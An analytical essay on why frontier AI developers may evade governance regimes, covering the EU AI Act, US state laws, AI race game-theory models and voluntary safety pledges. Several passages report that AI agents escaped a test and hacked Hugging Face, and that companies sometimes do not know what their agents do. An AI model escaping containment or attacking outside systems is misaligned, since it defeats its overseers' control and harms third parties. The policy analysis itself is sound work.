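# Why the most capable AI developers may ignore governance regimes, and how enforcement can bind them

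## What it means for a developer to ignore a governance regime

AI governance is the collection of laws, agreements and voluntary pledges through which governments, companies and international bodies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all frontier developers. A governance regime is a set of rules, voluntary or binding, together with whoever monitors and enforces them. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and a pledge that a few companies sign and enforce themselves.

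Developers do not all have the same reasons to obey a governance regime, because they differ in their outside option, which is what they would earn or achieve by staying out of it. Suppose a firm with thirty employees sells software for sorting job applications, and half its customers are in one country. When that country's regulator demands a change, the firm has a poor outside option, because it would lose half its income by refusing. A leading laboratory may have a good one if ministries, banks and armed forces in the same country want to keep using its models. If the regulator threatens to shut the laboratory out, some of the strongest objections will come from inside the government, so the laboratory can bargain.

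In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit security flaws that software makers had not yet discovered. It chose to give the model only to a group of critical-infrastructure providers. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an opinion article published that month in Just Security, argued that no government could have stopped a wide release, and that the US government had come to depend on a company with which it was in open dispute. The second claim is plausible, but the first looks overstated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that in June the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Officials did this through export law, without any regime for AI. Anthropic had also restricted the model voluntarily,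 so the episode is evidence of leverage rather than defiance.

### Being inside a regime and obeying it

Participation means being inside a regime, either by signing it or by falling under its jurisdiction. Compliance means doing what the regime requires of its participants. For example, anyone who drives on a public road is subject to the speed limit, whether or not she agrees with it, so a driver who speeds there participates without complying. A farmer who drives only on his own track is outside the limit. A heavier fine may slow the driver on the road but has no effect on the farmer, and if it is heavy enough, it gives other people a reason to keep off public roads.

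Legislators can make a developer subject to a law without its consent. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the act, a state law on frontier models, applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, and that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether it applies. A voluntary pledge covers only developers that sign it, and only for as long as they like, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of good conduct. A developer can also act as a rule would require without being under any rule, roughly as Anthropic did in April, so good conduct is weak evidence that a rule is working.

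Defection is narrower than non-compliance, because it means breaking or leaving a shared restraint while others keep to it. A developer gains no advantage over its rivals by skipping a safety test that they all skip too. If each rival spends two months on the test, the developer that skips it reaches customers two months earlier. Formal models of AI races are meant to capture the value of that head start.

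### Four ways to escape the rules

A developer can avoid a regime's constraints by never joining, by leaving, by breaking the rules secretly, or by getting the rules changed.

Staying out of a regime is easiest when it is voluntary. After the Mythos announcement, the White House briefly considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. According to CSIS, the order it issued in June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the federal government early access to their models. A company that declines to take part breaks no rule. Even when a law is binding, a developer can stay outside it by keeping its model out of the territory the law covers, or by staying below the threshold at which the law starts to apply.

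Leaving means withdrawing from a pledge or from a market. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. He said inconsistent state rules could weigh most on smaller businesses and lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. This is a prediction from a representative of an industry that wants fewer such rules. But it usefully corrects the opening contrast, since a small firm can leave too, though it usually lacks a customer powerful enough to ask the regulator to bring it back. Open defiance is a halfway case, in which a developer refuses to obey the regime but keeps selling in the market. It works only if the authorities do not dare to close the market.

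Whether a developer can break rules in secret depends on what the enforcer can see. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In early November the European Commission sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Nobody has established that either company broke the Act, but a regulator that relies on companies' own reports would have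 the same trouble with a company that meant to hide something.

Developers can also try to change the rules so that compliance requires little of them, which is usually lawful. New York legislators at first wanted the RAISE Act to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they removed the requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. Industry groups have also pressed for a single national standard, and the Trump administration has sought preemption, in which federal law or federal action overrides state laws. Neither effort has succeeded so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The trade group CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but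 he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the main House bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company may lobby against a rule because the rule is bad, but its motive makes no difference to the strength of the regime.

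A developer can take three of these routes without breaking any rules. Penalties for breaking rules directly affect only a developer that stays in the regime and cheats, so a regime that relies on them alone leaves the other routes open.

### Commercial, geopolitical and military pressure

The commercial pressure comes from customers and investors who reward whoever releases a better model first. A developer that delays a release to test it bears the losses from the delay, while other people get most of the safety benefit. An anonymous expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) expected firms to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was likely, and compared them with car makers and chemical companies. Another participant was more hopeful and thought developers could make the race less intense with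 a little coordination, for example by founding a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, through which they would police one another. That participant was less confident about relations between states.

Geopolitical pressure affects developers indirectly, by leading governments to treat them leniently or protect them. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has directed US policy towards winning an AI race, above all against China, and has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a European penalty against an American laboratory could become a dispute between governments. Legislators who favour stricter rules face the same pressure, and Lau and colleagues note that a new cross-party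 group in the House of Representatives wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

Armed forces add another pressure because they judge a system against what an adversary may have. A commander who expects the other side to field a better model has reason to want the newest one at once and to keep outside inspectors away from it. A developer that supplies armed forces gains revenue and a protector. This argument rests on incentives, and secrecy makes it hard to check against events. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave a related warning that states developing autonomous weapons in secret may produce systems that threaten people well beyond the intended conflict.

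### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act applies to companies operating in the EU that provide general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests. It is less clear what results the Commission can demand, because the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks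 but does not specify by how much. Just Security pointed out this weakness before the powers took effect.

No federal statute in the United States specifically binds frontier developers, and of the three state laws that do, only California's SB 53 is in force. It has applied to frontier laboratories since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, and the state opened a registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae reported in *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York can penalise violations, though a spokesperson would not explain how the state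 would act against a company that fails to register. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, places similar duties on large developers and requires independent audits. The California and New York laws impose enforceable disclosure duties, but neither lets a regulator halt a model's deployment, as Just Security notes. The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers only its signatories and is voluntary, so nobody can compel them to keep to it.

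### What 272 experts expected from weak governance

Estimates of how much harm follows when developers escape governance still rest largely on opinion. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons before answering again. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective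 efforts to reduce the risks.

If nothing changes, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) at 16.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.0 to 21.6. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17 percent for competitive dynamics and governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI. With pragmatic efforts, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. This may be because the experts thought racing relatively easy to restrain, or because the risks that started highest had the most room to fall. The study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

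One anonymous participant in the survey also claimed that governance failure directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. This participant put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent, far above the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues printed the comment as a representative piece of reasoning, but the panel never rated the causal claim. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in their discussion. Competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, which tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. Developers and governance bodies, the two groups the experts held most responsible for managing AI risks, may therefore weaken together.

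These percentages are experts' beliefs, and they may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record. Only 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, compared with 155 for governance failure, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. The percentages can't be added together because the categories overlap, and a catastrophe that begins with a race could count under several of them. The experts answered before the agent incidents of 2026 and before the Commission gained its powers, and nobody asked them which measures would make a developer follow the rules.

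## What a developer gains by racing, and whether leaders or laggards defect

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed thought a race between developers would be dangerous, but the survey results do not explain why a developer would join one. To study this, game theorists model the race as a game, in which each player's payoff depends on every player's choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. For example, two shops on the same street may both open on Sundays even though both owners would rather stay home, because a shop that closed alone would lose customers to the other.

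Formal models of AI races differ on whether the leader or the laggards have more reason to cut corners. Their results differ mostly because of a few assumptions about what winning is worth, who suffers from a disaster and what rivals can see.

### How a lead pays for caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

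A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The second team's AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile only if

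s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, after rearranging, s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. The table shows the resulting safety level for two gaps and two levels of enmity.

| Gap between first and second (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
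| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

A gap of 0.1 means the second team could catch up by giving up 0.1 more safety than the leader. The leader wins in every row of the table, but with a gap this small it takes enormous risks, because the second team would overtake it if it were more careful. When the gap is large, overtaking is too dangerous to be worth it, so the leader can use its advantage to take precautions.

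The result changes when each team knows only its own capability. Each then chooses a safety level in proportion to that capability, up to complete safety, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if the teams know nothing about capabilities, and 67 percent if they know their own, whether or not they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can make a race more dangerous, and found that adding teams usually does too.

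Each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to what its rivals do. It also gains nothing from winning sooner or by a wider margin, so a team with a large lead can easily give up some of it for safety. A company that earns more for every month it stays ahead has a reason to keep even the part of its lead that it doesn't need to win.

### When a rule helps the developers it restrains

Real developers decide repeatedly how careful to be, so *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and the last one brings a large prize. In every round a developer plays either SAFE, which costs money and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which avoids the cost and moves it forward at a higher speed, v. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that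 plays UNSAFE half the time faces half that risk. A developer that plays UNSAFE may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

When the prize is large and close, the small benefits hardly matter. Two UNSAFE developers reach the prize v times as fast as two SAFE developers, and either pair splits it evenly, but each UNSAFE developer keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both developers are therefore better off if both play SAFE than if both play UNSAFE when 1 > v(1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 − 1/v.

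The other comparison is for a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE. If it plays SAFE, it gets half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If it plays UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one. On average, UNSAFE wins three times as much as SAFE, so SAFE is the better choice only if 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

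If UNSAFE development is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent:

- When the risk of a setback is above 78 percent, developers play SAFE anyway, and a rule makes no difference.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if they all played SAFE, but they drift into playing UNSAFE. A rule that stops them makes them better off.
- Below 33 percent, playing UNSAFE is best for each developer and for all of them together, so a rule against it makes them worse off.

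If the prize is very far off, the small benefits matter more than the prize, and SAFE play spreads more easily. Han and colleagues found that encouraging more risk-taking would even be beneficial in some of these cases.

"Better off" here means a higher average payoff for the developers. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the racers share the setback, but a regulator also has to count harm to outsiders, which would lower the level of risk at which a rule becomes worthwhile. The claim that regulation can do damage is therefore strongest for technologies whose failures mostly hurt the companies that build them.

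### Whether two rivals can hold each other back

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

In this model, each firm can choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the leader moves further above the threshold. The danger depends only on the leader's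 position, so a follower does not add to it by catching up.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing profile, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may also race for a while, but then pauses until its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance together at speed g.

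The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with the profit a firm gives up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the risk to one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant level of risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk. A firm that slows alone from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms slow to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss.

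In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so these costs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, only the racing profile is an equilibrium. If it is above 1, only the pacing profile is an equilibrium, and a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, both profiles are equilibria. Perpetual racing is therefore an equilibrium whenever the effective hazard is no greater than (1 − g)α.

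In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead. Against a rival that always races, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so racing is better by 1.5 percent. An agreement could help most in this range, because the firms need a reason to expect restraint from each other more than they need a heavy penalty.

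A leader does not always pause, even in the pacing profile. If its capability is already far above the safety threshold, it races forever, because its existing model would stay dangerous during a pause and it would lose a great deal of growth waiting for the threshold to catch up. This suggests that pacing is easier to agree on early. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms also favour pacing, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

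#### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up from a pace of g to full speed (1) therefore gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. With a lag of six months and g = 0.5, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. The rival can respond by racing, but it can't close the gap.

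When the risk is intermediate, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is below a certain length. With any lag, pacing fails if the risk is very low and lasts if it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which conflicts less than it seems to with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In Armstrong's model, teams cannot respond to each other's moves, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees a rival speeding up can speed up in return, and that prospect discourages cheating. Real developers do revise their plans when rivals move, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether developers should reveal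 their progress. But it has only two firms, and a third that joined the race later could upset an arrangement between them.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A developer has several reasons to hurry, and rules do not affect them all equally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three of these reasons in a model of three identical laboratories. The laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

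Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a laboratory accepted it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, a running total of risk from which he calculates the probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that slows all three laboratories at once, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent (0.0025). A racing laboratory requires 8.3 percent, which has three parts:

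- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because money that arrives sooner is worth more.
- Hazard to others contributes 0.50 points. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, so it demands three times the reduction before it will wait.
- The contest contributes 7.5 points. In the model, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by 2.5.

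Racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they spend almost nothing on capability research and take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set the strength of the contest to make them race that fast, rather than measuring it in the industry. The 7.5 points are what the other two reasons leave unexplained, so they would change if the assumed speed did.

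The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75, the figures are 69 and 20 percent.

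In the main version of the model, the reduction in hazard that a laboratory demands rises with the number of competitors, from 5.0 percent a month with two laboratories to 10.6 percent with four. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that laboratories actually publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

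He infers that the White House Accord will not slow the race. The accord calls for signatories to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it sets no limit on speed, so a laboratory still gains as much from going faster. The audits might lead companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory in the model raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories would reduce the benefit by racing harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the probability to 4.1 percent.

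The accord does not mention speed, so the inference follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model. He does not model how well the audits would work, so his calculation leaves out the delay that would result if an auditor persuaded a company to postpone a dangerous release.

Restraint by a single company also achieves little in the model. If one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that they use for research from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

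### What people did when they fell behind

Models assume that players work out their best choice, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, paired them and told them to act as companies developing a technology. They analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round of each game onwards.

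In each round, each of the two participants chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the two shared it if they were level.

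A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The risk also applied to players who tied for first, but not to a player who finished second.

The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered hypotheses. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 percent. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

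The finding in the title comes from a later exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out the participant's first choice, the effect was about 21 percent and not significant (p = 0.113). The effect also appears to reverse for participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, since the estimates imply that they were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

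The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had played Unsafe (p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race. Winners also tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, as expected, because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

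The rules gave the player who was behind an extra reason to choose Unsafe, because the setback applied only to those who finished first. An AI disaster could also harm the company in second place. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves, but weaker evidence that falling behind causes them to do so. When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to language models, the models followed no common policy, and in several of them the effect of race position was weak, reversed or impossible to estimate reliably.

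### Whether leaders or laggards have more reason to defect

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lets its rival close the gap, and the leader's profits fall as the rival improves. A follower that pauses gives up growth but has no lead to protect. The leader is also likely to have the strongest bargaining position with regulators.

The opposite case is that a leader far enough ahead can test its model thoroughly and still release it first. Armstrong and colleagues find that when teams know only their own capabilities, the weakest take the most risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the follower races. A leader may even welcome a speed limit that applies equally to everyone, since it would keep the leader in front. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

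A developer's position in the race may make little difference. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology that they will later use to compete. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but leave the technology less powerful. Whenever the players settle on choices without randomising, they all choose the same level of safety, even if they value winning differently.

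Whether leaders or laggards defect depends largely on whether profit comes from finishing first or from the size of the lead. Suppose a rule requires every developer to spend two months testing a model before release, and the second developer is six months behind. If only first place is profitable, neither has much reason to skip the test, because skipping it wouldn't change the order. If the second developer is only one month behind, it can take first place by skipping the test, which gives the leader reason to skip it too. But if every extra month in front brings more profit, even a leader that is six months ahead gains by defecting.

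Whether a leader complies also depends on the kind of rule. A developer with a long lead can complete a two-month test and still be ahead. A pause that lasts until safety research catches up could use up the whole lead, so a leader that willingly complies with testing might still refuse to pause.

Whether leaders or laggards are more likely to defect also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. If it would end everyone's profits, the leader has the most to lose, since it earns the most. If it would hurt only the winner, as in the experiment, a developer that expects to lose the race also expects no harm from the risks it takes. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adds another factor for states, the chance that the less knowledgeable side will overtake the other.

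These results do not support a general claim that the most capable developers have the strongest motive to defect. A close rival can have as strong a motive, and a leader with a comfortable margin may have little reason to cut corners unless its profits keep growing with its lead. The better argument for worrying about leaders is that they may escape punishment, which the models do not test. In the game of Han and colleagues, any developer caught playing UNSAFE loses its earnings for the round. None of these models includes a regulator that spares a developer because the government needs its product.

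## Voluntary commitments under competitive pressure

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to. Much of the governance of frontier AI still consists of such promises. A regulator may pursue a company that misleads its customers or investors, but nobody can fine a company simply for abandoning a voluntary commitment. Otherwise, any consequences have to come from the company's staff, customers, rivals or the public.

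### What holds a company to its word

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how responsible practices are supposed to spread between competing AI companies through a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect among customers and in the media. He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, though he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

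The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience, and the blogger thezvi doubts part of it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so applicants have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them, and rivals may then overestimate how much a practice helps with hiring. Staff can also resign in protest. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A resignation attracts attention, but the people who stay still make the decisions.

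Customers are a weaker check, because they pay for what a model can do, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. The public can punish a broken promise only if somebody notices, and outsiders are unlikely to notice when a company shortens a test that it never described in detail.

Another difficulty is that companies make promises before they face strong pressure to break them. A magazine profile copied on Readwise describes this pressure at Anthropic, whose founders had in effect promised to slow down if their technology looked dangerous. The promise came up days before the company released its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

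### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have responded to this pressure by writing exceptions for it into their commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets capability levels and the safeguards a model needs at each one. In the early versions, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. By October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower those safeguards if a rival passed one of the levels without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, went further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

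Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this, since one laboratory slowing down alone reduced risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. That is still a large reduction, so the argument doesn't show that a lone pause is useless.

Critics answer that such a condition may never be met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to another Anthropic pledge, under which the company would slow down if all its competitors slowed down too. At least one competitor will always refuse, the article argues, so Anthropic will never have to act on its promise. The condition in version 3.0 is easier to meet, since it requires only a lead, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one. The policy also no longer calls for a pause when a rival is close behind, which is when the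 danger is greatest in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

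The case for the provision is that strict safeguards achieve little if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. If a rival's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a criminal whom OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's, so the refusal prevents few attacks. This argument is reasonable for misuse but poor for loss of control, because if one company's agents might escape from a test, a second company with equally weak controls adds more agents that might escape. The provision also relies on OpenAI to assess the overall risk itself, when it would be losing customers to the laxer company. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the provision may not last in this form.

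### How companies kept the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that leading AI companies had agreed to test their models internally and externally, work towards sharing information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. More companies joined later. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some explicitly said yes, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. FedScoop also cited an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on publicly reporting what systems could do. It was unclear whether the companies had taken any of these steps because of the pledge.

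*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept each of eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A low score means that outsiders could not confirm from public disclosures that a company had kept its commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it, because a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero.

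At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a stronger pledge. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledge did not depend on what rivals did, but each company chose its own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of the resulting documents in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. These scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies followed them, and publishing a plan was the easiest part of the pledge to keep.

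### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

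- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

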